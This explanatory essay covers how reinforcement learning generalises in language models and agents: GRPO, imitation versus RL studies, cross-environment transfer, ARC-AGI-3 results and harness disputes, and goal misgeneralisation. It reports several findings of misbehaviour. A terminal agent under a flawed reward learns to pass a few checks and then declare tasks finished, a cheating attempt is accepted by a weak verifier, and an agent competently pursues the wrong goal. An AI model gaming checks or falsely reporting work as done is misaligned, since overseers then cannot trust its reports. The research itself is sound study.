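Most of the researchers work at universities, so this study of π0.5 is more independent than Physical Intelligence's own tests, though one of the lead investigators also works there. The researchers used no real robots. When a policy starts from demonstrations and then improves in a simulator, those gains still have to carry over to real robots before anyone can rely on them in a kitchen.

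## Does starting from a pretrained language model supply the missing generality?

The robot policies that Korniak and colleagues trained could attempt tasks with unfamiliar objects because they had learned from demonstrations before they practised. A language model starts with far more knowledge, since it has learned to predict text on almost every subject. Some researchers think reinforcement learning has generalised poorly because it lacked this kind of prior knowledge.

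### The case against starting from nothing

Andrey Kurenkov made an early version of this argument in *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (The Gradient, 2018). He asks the reader to imagine learning a board game without ever having played any game before. A friend explains which moves are allowed, but not what they mean or how to win. The reader might manage to win after thousands of losses, but it would have been easier to ask the friend what the aim was.

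Kurenkov calls learning from reward alone "pure RL". He blames it for weaknesses in the agents of the time, including their need for enormous amounts of data, narrowness and tendency to break. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing itself. It took a day and thousands of lifetimes' worth of games to reach a rating that, he says, even the weakest human player has.

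Kurenkov argued that an agent can start from prior knowledge and later training can override it, so AlphaGo Zero could probably have begun with human games and ended up just as strong. He was responding to the usual defence of starting from scratch, which is that human knowledge can mislead an agent or limit what it finds. He wanted agents to get instructions, demonstrations and experience of other tasks, but he did not single out language.

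In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the "priors", meaning whatever the agent knows before it starts. Researchers spent decades on algorithms, and OpenAI then tried to turn games, websites and whole computers into environments. This produced the Dota 2 agent and the robot hand, but no agent that could use a computer, and nothing learned in one domain transferred to another. Yao thinks the priors were missing and that pretraining on text supplied them.

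Pretraining wasn't enough by itself. In 2019 Yao built an agent for text-based games on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The agent needed millions of steps to get better at one game and couldn't transfer what it learned to the next. He concluded that people cope with new games because they can think before they act, for example by working out that a dungeon is dangerous and that a locked chest may contain a weapon.

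An agent can do something similar if writing out its reasoning counts as an action. According to classical theory this should work badly, because it adds endless useless options. If one of two boxes contains a million dollars, a random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but adding 198 empty boxes reduces that to $5,000. Yao argues that a pretrained model can pick useful lines of thought even in an unfamiliar game, because it was trained on text containing similar ones.

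Yao's claim that "RL finally generalizes" can mean two things. The weaker meaning is that a single recipe now works for software engineering, mathematics, creative writing and using a mouse. AlphaZero's recipe was general in this way too, but its chess network couldn't play shogi. The stronger meaning is that training a model on one task makes it better at others. To test that, someone has to train a model on some tasks and evaluate it on different ones, preferably including tasks where text offers little help, such as the unfamiliar games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

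### How reinforcement fine-tuning works

Reinforcement fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further with reinforcement learning. The language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token (a word or part of one) is the action. In longer tasks, researchers often treat a whole turn, such as some reasoning followed by a command, as one action.

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

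1. The program picks a task, and the current model attempts it several times. Eight attempts is a typical number. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
2. A verifier checks each attempt. In the simplest case, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group to get an advantage.
4. Training makes every token of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of an attempt with a negative advantage less likely.
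5. The updated model makes a new group of attempts, usually at another task.

For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the advantage as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward and std is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, or about +1.73, and each failure has one of about −0.58.

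| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The update uses PPO's clipped objective, with this advantage in place of a critic's estimate. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a version that also subtracts a penalty, $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model. Some developers omit the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero.

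GRPO doesn't need a critic, which for a language model is typically a second network about as large as the first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this saves memory, but developers often have to collect many more attempts per task, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. GRPO also gives every task its own baseline, which critics in Procgen could provide only when they were given the level's index number.

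If the eight attempts all fail or all succeed, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the task. The learnability score $p(1-p)$ follows the same logic and is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1.

The starting point matters because this kind of learning needs successful attempts to reinforce. If a model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts is $1-(1-p)^8$. That is 57% when $p$ is 10%, 7.7% when $p$ is 1%, and less than one in a thousand when $p$ is 0.01%. A network with random weights would do far worse. If the only correct answer were 20 tokens long and the model chose each token from 100,000 options, a random guess would succeed once in $10^{100}$ attempts. Pretraining therefore makes this kind of learning possible as well as faster.

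### Imitation and trial and error compared

The main alternative to reinforcement learning (RL) is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. The title of Chu and colleagues' 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, summarises their view of the two methods, and other groups have since reported the same contrast.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compare reinforcement learning with imitation fairly directly. They trained copies of two small Qwen models from Alibaba on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy of each model learned by GRPO, with a reward only for the right final answer. The other imitated solutions written by a larger model. They tested all the copies on mathematics and on five sets of multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and common sense. The table shows the percentage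 of correct answers, and the general score is the average across those five sets.

| Model | Test | Before | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 (mathematics) | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 38.0 | 32.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 (mathematics) | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 53.7 | 40.8 | 55.6 |

Unlike imitation, GRPO didn't damage the models' general knowledge, but it is less clear whether it added much. Over half of the smaller model's gain in general knowledge came from one set of common-sense questions, where its score rose from 20.1% to 50.5%. Those questions have five options, so the model started at chance and may mostly have learned to answer in the expected format. The larger model fell from 77.6% to 76.1% on the same questions, and its average gain over all five sets was about two points.

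Shi and colleagues attribute the contrast solely to the training method, which seems too strong a claim. They used a learning rate 50 times as high for imitation as for GRPO, so the imitating copies may simply have moved further from where they started. The imitating copies also learned from another model's text, while GRPO reinforced sentences the model had written itself. I expect both differences to matter, and a comparison with matched learning rates would be an easy way to find out.

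### Can the trained model do anything new?

In games, reinforcement learning found strategies that nobody taught the agent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether it does the same for language models or only makes them more reliable at things they could already do.

Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. With $k=1$, this is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, it shows which problems the model can solve at all. The following success rates are invented.

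| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made this model 15 times as accurate, but it can no longer solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They tested open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The fine-tuned versions solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the original models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its fine-tuned version at $k=128$.

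A model with hundreds of attempts could sometimes hit the right number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model had solved 25 of these, with at least one sound solution for 24. The trained model had also solved 25, with at least one sound solution for 23. Luck is much less of a problem in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests.

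They conclude that the original model limits what current training can achieve, but that learning from a stronger model's solutions could extend what a model can solve. This complicates the claim that imitation memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. A model can learn a new method by imitation only if the method already appears in someone else's solutions, but it may not learn one through GRPO at all.

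This may happen because, at a success rate of 1%, only one in 13 of GRPO's groups of attempts at problem B is usable, while every update for problem A changes weights that both problems share. Nothing prevents those changes from making the rare solution to B even rarer.

How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A success rate of 1% is useful only if something can pick out the one good answer in a hundred. Without such a check, raising the success rate from 5% to 90% gives users most of what they could want. The idea of an upper limit also makes sense only for a realistic number of attempts, $k$, because with enough attempts even random typing would produce every solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the original models needed only 128 to 1,024 attempts.

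They also don't claim that the limit is permanent, and they suggest larger training runs, better exploration and tasks with many turns. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model past its starting point. This is plausible by the same arithmetic. A model that never solves a hard task gets no signal from it, but practice on easier tasks may raise its success rate until groups of eight begin to contain successes. So the 2025 result is best read as a finding about particular training runs on fairly small models, not as a law about reinforcement learning.

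### Switching the gains on and off

Shi and colleagues looked for the same thing inside the network. They trained a sparse crosscoder, which describes the internal activity of two models using one shared list of features. They could then check whether each feature belongs to both models or mainly to one.

Most features were shared. Imitation added many that the original model lacked, mostly early in training. GRPO added few, and the ones that stood out kept changing until late in the run.

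The researchers then collected the questions that the GRPO model got right and the original got wrong. They selected the features that were more active in the GRPO model on all five general question sets. This left 50 features in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the other. Setting these features to zero in the GRPO models made them fail on 14% to 46% of the collected questions. Forcing the same features to a high value in the original models fixed between 12.5% and 56% of their mistakes. The effects also appeared on two question sets that the researchers had not used to choose the features.

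The choice of questions weakens this as evidence that the original model already had the knowledge and needed only a small change to use it. The questions were selected so that the GRPO model starts with a perfect score and the original starts with zero, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, a model that dropped its wrong answer and picked one of the other three at random would gain about 33 points. The reported gains there were 36 and 12.5 points. Some other gains were larger, up to 56 points, so chance may not explain everything. Disturbing the same number of randomly chosen features, and checking the questions that the original model had answered correctly, would show how much of the effect chance doesn't explain.

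### From one environment to another

Mathematics problems and quiz questions at least have the same form: a question goes in and an answer comes out. An agent that shops online or moves through a house faces different observations and different commands in each place. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested transfer between five environments of this kind:

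- WebShop, a simulated online shop
- SearchQA, questions to answer with the help of a search engine
- TextCraft, a text game about crafting items in Minecraft
- ALFWorld, household tasks in a series of rooms
- BabyAI, a simple grid world

They trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one environment at a time, with eight attempts per task, and tested them in all five. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's scores out of 100.

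| Trained in | Score there before | Score there after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Training raised the two models' scores in the environment they were trained in by 15 to 79 points. In other environments, the average gain was 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. The score fell in 12 of the 40 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment.

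The "before" column shows that these models could act in all five environments before any reinforcement learning, because they could read the instructions. That part of their generality came from pretraining, as Shunyu Yao says. An untrained DQN agent, by contrast, can't play any game, and one trained on Breakout can't play Pong. Reinforcement learning then improved the language models mostly in the environments where they had trained.

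Transfer was best where the environments had something in common. Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's score in WebShop by 18.5 points. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one had learned to search for the key details.

The worst result came from training on BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step. The larger model's WebShop score dropped from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the model had learned to depend on the list and struggled to choose valid actions without it. If so, this failure is the same kind as the one with Sonic's timer, because in both cases a cue that always worked in training was missing in the test.

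Results were much better within a single environment, where a model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks improved by 60 points on the harder ones. The order of the training tasks also mattered. On the hard TextCraft tasks, the larger model scored 52.3 after training on a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and 64.0 after training on the easy ones first.

Developers can also train in more environments. When Xi and colleagues further trained their WebShop model in TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft and lost only 0.2 points in WebShop. Training in all five environments one after another gave final scores similar to those from training in them mixed together. Adding environments is useful in practice, but it works by making unfamiliar environments familiar, as adding levels did in CoinRun.

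### Old skills in new combinations

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic account. (The first author is Yihang Yao, not the Shunyu Yao of *The Second Half*.) A terminal agent types commands into a computer, for example to repair a program or set up a server. The researchers distinguish skills from behaviours. A skill is getting a single step right, such as writing a correct search command or installing a package. A behaviour is a pattern over many steps, such as looking around before acting, checking the result before finishing, or giving up on an approach that isn't working.

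The "agentic compositional generalization" hypothesis is that a model gets its skills from pretraining and imitation, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches it behaviours that select and combine those skills. Checking one's work, for example, is useful in almost any task, so learning to do it while debugging could also help a model with data analysis, provided it already has the skills that task requires.

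They tested this in several ways, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. To see what reinforcement learning changed, they had another language model record which of 60 skills appeared in the agent's attempts at 589 tasks, before and after training. Skills that appeared together before training still tended to appear together afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83. The pattern of which tasks used similar sets of skills changed much more, with a correlation of only 0.27. The agent was apparently using the same skills on different tasks.

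They also tried to predict from the record of an attempt whether it had succeeded. They report the AUC, the probability that the prediction ranks a random successful attempt above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Predictions based on twelve features of the agent's behaviour had an AUC of 0.64 before reinforcement learning and 0.74 after. Predictions based on the list of skills had an AUC of about 0.55 both times.

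The comparison is uneven because the hypothesis defines a skill as carrying out a step correctly, but the record shows only that a skill appeared. An agent that writes a bad search command can get the same mark as one that writes a good one. A measure of whether agents carry out steps correctly might predict success much better.

The behaviour figures are only correlations. An agent that is stuck will repeat itself, so repetition could be a symptom of failure rather than a cause. Yao and colleagues tested this by changing the reward for the two behaviours that best predicted success. When they rewarded the agent for verifying its work before finishing, it verified more often but didn't solve more tasks. When they penalised it for repeating nearly the same command with nearly the same result, it repeated itself less and solved more tasks. Of the two behaviours, only avoiding repetition seems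 to have been worth teaching directly.

In the most direct test of generalisation, the researchers sorted the training tasks into eight domains, such as debugging, security and numerical work, and trained agents on all eight or on fewer. They then tested each agent on about 300 other tasks from all eight domains.

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, 2 domains | 49.2% |
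| Reinforcement learning, 4 domains | 53.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, 8 domains | 53.9% |

An agent trained only on debugging and systems tasks achieved almost four fifths of the full gain. Its success rate in the data domain, which it had never practised, rose from 29.2% to 47.7%.

The two groups changed different things, so this result need not contradict Xi and colleagues'. Yao's domains all share one terminal, one set of commands and one way of presenting tasks, and the tasks come from a single collection. Xi's environments differ in all of these. A model that has learned not to repeat a failed command can apply that habit to new subject matter, but a habit of reading actions off a list fails in an environment that doesn't provide one.

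### Better verifiers or more environments?

If reinforcement learning mainly shapes behaviour, the choice of which behaviour the verifier rewards matters a great deal. GRPO can strongly reinforce a verifier's mistake. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, but a weak verifier accepts one that cheated. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the seven that didn't cheat each get −0.38.

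Yao and colleagues examined TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 artificial terminal environments, and found at least one defect in more than 60% of them. Typically, the verifier checked too little or didn't match the task. Their training recipe, RIVER, removes the defective environments and any that a strong model fails twice in a row, leaving about 3,500. It can also add the penalty for repetition.

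Reinforcement learning on fewer than 30% of the environments improved models of 2 to 27 billion parameters more than training on the full collection did. The gains were on average 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. These percentages compare improvements, not final scores, and the figures for the full collection come from its developers' own report. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with the whole recipe still failed at most of the tasks, averaging 19.4 out of 100 on four benchmarks, compared with 12.5 after imitation alone and 17.8 for the best competing model of its size.

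The result is good evidence that adding thousands of badly made environments can be worse than adding none. It is weaker evidence that verifiers are the reason, because the filter also removed tasks that were too hard, which would have produced mostly empty groups even with good verifiers.

A model's prior knowledge also affects how it responds to a flawed reward. In an earlier experiment with a different, unfiltered collection of tasks, the researchers gave partial credit for passing some of a task's checks. When they started from a model that had imitated a narrow range of demonstrations, training raised its score on tasks like those in the collection but lowered its score on outside benchmarks. The agent had learned to satisfy a few checks and then declare the task finished. When they started from a model that had imitated a much wider range of demonstrations, the same flawed reward improved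 its results on the outside benchmarks. They suggest that an agent that can complete a task is less likely to settle for the shortcut.

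## Can today's systems play games they have never seen?

The language-model agents that Xi and colleagues trained improved mostly in the environments where they had practised. An unfamiliar video game is a harder test of generality, because the player first has to work out what the controls do and sometimes what counts as winning. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, argued with several colleagues in 2026 that no AI system can yet play unfamiliar games the way people can.

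They propose that a system should be able to play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam, an online shop for computer games, or in Apple's App Store, after no more playing time than a person would need. A skilled human needs perhaps tens of hours, according to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary by the university's engineering school. The system may not make up for slow learning with earlier exposure to the game or with massive simulation. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as saying that the field is "nowhere near solving" this.

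Togelius and colleagues find a different weakness in each existing method. Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than a person does, and the resulting agents often fail after small changes to a game, as the altered Atari games showed. Programs that plan ahead are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about games but few records of game states and the actions players took in them. They also have no good way to build up knowledge over many hours of play. When a language model does finish a well-known game, it usually relies on software that engineers built for that game and does much worse without it.

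Popular Science illustrates the difference in learning speed with a curiosity-driven agent that may need four million keyboard interactions to finish a game. At 30 actions a second, that is about 37 hours of continuous play, whereas a person usually works out the mechanics of a new game in under 10 hours. Comparing hours understates the agent's disadvantage, because it acts faster than a person. But finishing a game takes more than understanding its mechanics, so these figures don't give a reliable ratio of learning speeds.

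The standard leaves unclear how much experience of *other* games a system may have. A skilled player has usually played dozens and expects a key to open a door. Denying the machine any similar experience would be unfair, so the sensible requirement is that neither has played this particular game before.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a smaller test of the same ability, in March 2026. Its two-dimensional puzzle games come without instructions, so the player has to work out how to play. The model receives a text version of the screen and the current level number, then chooses an action. After each action, it receives the updated screen. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter.

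The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the baseline. If that person needed $h$ actions for a level and the model needed $a$, the model's score for the level is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the person took 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels are weighted more heavily. Thinking time doesn't lower the score, which counts only actions that change the game.

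The square is meant to stop models from scoring well through blind trial and error. It also makes progress look sudden, because a model that halves its number of actions quadruples its score. A score of 30% could mean that a model solved every level with 1.8 times as many actions as the baseline player, or that it matched that player on some levels and failed the rest.

People can solve all the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%, while Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that humans reliably score above 90%. To average 90%, people would have to take only about 5% more actions than the second-best of ten players on a typical level. OpenAI's estimate therefore seems more plausible, even though the company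 benefits from a low human score.

### From half a percent to nearly everything

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at release, 0.37%. ARC Prize revised the results in April, which put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. The table shows the main steps since then. The last column converts each score into a number of actions, assuming the model solved every level and was equally inefficient on all of them.

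| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Actions compared with the baseline player |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 14 times as many |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 3.6 times |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1.8 times |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | 1.3 times |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% | about the same |

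The early models mostly got stuck rather than finishing every level slowly. In one game that OpenAI describes, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level by late July.

Scores have since reached 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score, so these are best compared with Astra's 99.9%, not its 62.7%.

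ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also reports that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. This way of playing is much closer to what Togelius and colleagues say is missing than to memorised play.

Astra's weights stay fixed while it plays. It keeps what it learns about a game in the text it carries from one move to the next, so it resembles DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which also learned new tasks through its memory. This still counts as zero-shot generalisation. ARC Prize's results can't show how much of the ability comes from pretraining and how much from reinforcement fine-tuning.

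### What the model is allowed to remember

A large part of the dispute about these scores concerns the harness, the software that feeds the model its observations and keeps its memory. OpenAI began it in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The company examined the model's attempts and identified two problems with the official harness:

- After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.
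- When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages, and the model lost its record of what it had tried early on.

OpenAI then ran the model with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. (News reports compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on unpublished games, so the comparison isn't sound.)

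François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every customer. He acknowledges that companies using different settings may not be competing on equal terms, but finds this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations.

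ARC Prize tested Astra with both, at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

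With the Standard harness, extra reasoning raised the score a lot. It also lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, it made almost no difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none". This fits OpenAI's explanation. Extra reasoning at each move can partly make up for losing earlier conclusions, but it is hardly needed when the model retains them.

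The Next Web's title suggests that the harness deserves the credit for the 99.9%. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness hand-built for that game, and 0% on a game the harness had not been built for. That harness deserved credit for the high score because its developers had already solved part of the first game, but their solution did not help with the second. The Provider Adapter contains no such knowledge of the games, and it worked on games that neither the model nor the harness's developers were supposed to have seen.

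Human testers can also remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the higher figure seems a fair measure of what the whole system can do. The lower figure is better for comparing models from different companies. Even by that measure, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks.

### Training for this kind of game

The companies may also have prepared their models for games like these. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has the same format, and 25 of them are public. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and fine-tune a model on them with reinforcement learning, using each game as its own verifier. The unpublished games would then be closer to new levels from a familiar generator than to a different distribution.

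ARC Prize (2026) points out that a system can't memorise hidden games. But it can still practise for a long time on similar games, which was enough for the CoinRun agent that trained on unlimited levels.

Comparing models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 and ARC-AGI-2 gives a hint about whether skill at abstract puzzles is enough to succeed on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark from the same organisation, consists of static puzzles with no game to explore. If puzzle skill were enough, models that score higher on ARC-AGI-2 should also score higher on ARC-AGI-3.

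| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Something other than skill at static puzzles separates these models. It could be practice on interactive games or broader training in long tasks with many steps, and differences between harnesses may explain some of the gap.

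There is some evidence that the skill extends beyond this format. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen, and beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. OpenAI chose these examples, and people have written at length about both series, so these games are weaker tests than games unlike any existing ones. Even so, a model trained only to solve small grid puzzles probably couldn't manage them.

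Even with this kind of preparation, the result would have some value, because the model still has to discover each game's rules. People also prepare for new games by playing old ones. But if models did well because they had practised on thousands of grid puzzles, we should expect less from them in a game that works differently, just as practice with one type of grasp helped a robot only with objects of a similar shape.

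Public games may not be good preparation for the hidden ones, though. One entrant in ARC Prize's competition found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden games.

### Writing the simulator first

Togelius and colleagues object that planning needs a fast simulator. A language model may be able to write one. Lehrach and colleagues (2025) introduced this approach in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. It has three steps:

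1. A language model reads the rules of a game and records of some matches, and writes a program that calculates the result of any move.
2. The researchers check the program by comparing its predictions with what happened in matches played at random.
3. A tree search, similar to AlphaZero's, uses the program to look ahead and pick a move.

On newly invented board games, a system that searched for moves using a program describing the game beat a language model that chose its moves directly. This is a promising way to generalise because nothing has to be trained for the new game. The search works in any game that the program describes correctly.

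*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduces the advantage on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four but finds that the check in the second step is not good enough. A program can predict random matches accurately and still lead the search to play badly.

Rare rules are one reason to expect this. Suppose a special capture is possible in only one of every 1,000 positions that random players reach. A program that leaves out the rule still predicts 99.9% of positions correctly. But a good opponent will aim for the positions where the capture is possible, and the search will choose moves that allow it because the simulator doesn't include the rule. A high score on the check therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy in serious play, which produces a different distribution of positions.

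This approach also starts from written rules, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't provide. Astra's symbolic notes seem to do a similar job without being given any. Both require a game that can be described in a manageable set of rules. That is reasonable for a board game or a grid puzzle, but much harder for a three-dimensional world with physics and dozens of characters.

### Games that people actually buy

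*AI GameStore* (2026) comes closer to Togelius's standard. It used language models, with people checking the work, to produce 100 simplified versions of the most popular games in the App Store and on Steam. Seven leading models then played short episodes of these games. On most of the games, even the best models scored less than 10% of the human average.

This test is easier than the one Togelius and colleagues call for, since the games are simplified and the episodes short, but the models still failed. The study appeared in February 2026, a month before the best model then available scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. It is good evidence about that generation of models, but not about how Astra would do.

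*GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark that Togelius helped to create, tests language models on more than 100 arcade games in text form. The models followed the rules inconsistently. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius says that a language model can write a playable game from a single prompt but can't play it. He concluded that all the models he tested fail.

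Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, presented in 2025, plays three-dimensional commercial games. It combines an earlier game-playing agent with the reasoning of Gemini, Google's language model. According to Popular Science, the company calls it a significant step towards playing these games the way people do, including games it had not trained on. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes SIMA 2 among the systems that use the same trained weights in several commercial games. AlphaZero and DreamerV3 reused only their learning method from game to game.

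SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) carries out a person's instructions, such as collecting a certain material. Doing this in an unfamiliar game requires generalisation, because the agent has to recognise new objects and find its way around. But the person has already decided what is worth doing, which is a large part of learning a game, so following instructions successfully doesn't show that the agent could finish the game on its own.

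The strongest language models can now sometimes succeed at games they have never seen, at least when the games are short, turn-based puzzles. Many other models still fail at them. In October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%.

The more demanding claim still stands, because nobody has yet shown a system that can learn to play any popular game in the time a person needs. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test fast reactions, three-dimensional movement or whether a system can keep improving over tens of hours. Luo and colleagues, whose survey covers Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, still list transfer across interfaces and rules as an open problem. But Togelius and colleagues also doubted that current methods were suited to playing unfamiliar games at all. That doubt is harder to maintain now that language models can work out the rules of a small game without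 instructions, in about as few actions as a good human player.

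## How far can a learned policy be relied on outside its training distribution?

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is an average over games in which a bad move does no damage. Anyone who wants to use a policy where mistakes do damage also needs to know how often it will fail in unfamiliar situations, and whether it will fail by acting incompetently or by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in the same agent. It moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and earns rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from one episode to the next. In training, a partner bot that knows the order often goes first, so the agent learns to follow it. The researchers changed the test in two ways:

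- They flipped the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing sensible.
- They replaced the partner with a bot that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still moved around the obstacles well, but it followed the bot and lost points, ending up far below a random policy. Its past rewards were part of its input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

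The agent lost its competence when its view was flipped, which researchers call capability misgeneralisation. With the bad partner, it stayed competent but pursued the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when a system in a new situation still has the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal. They count an ability as present if a little extra training or a better prompt would bring it out. "Goal" here describes only what the agent does, so the definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally.

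### The coin that moved

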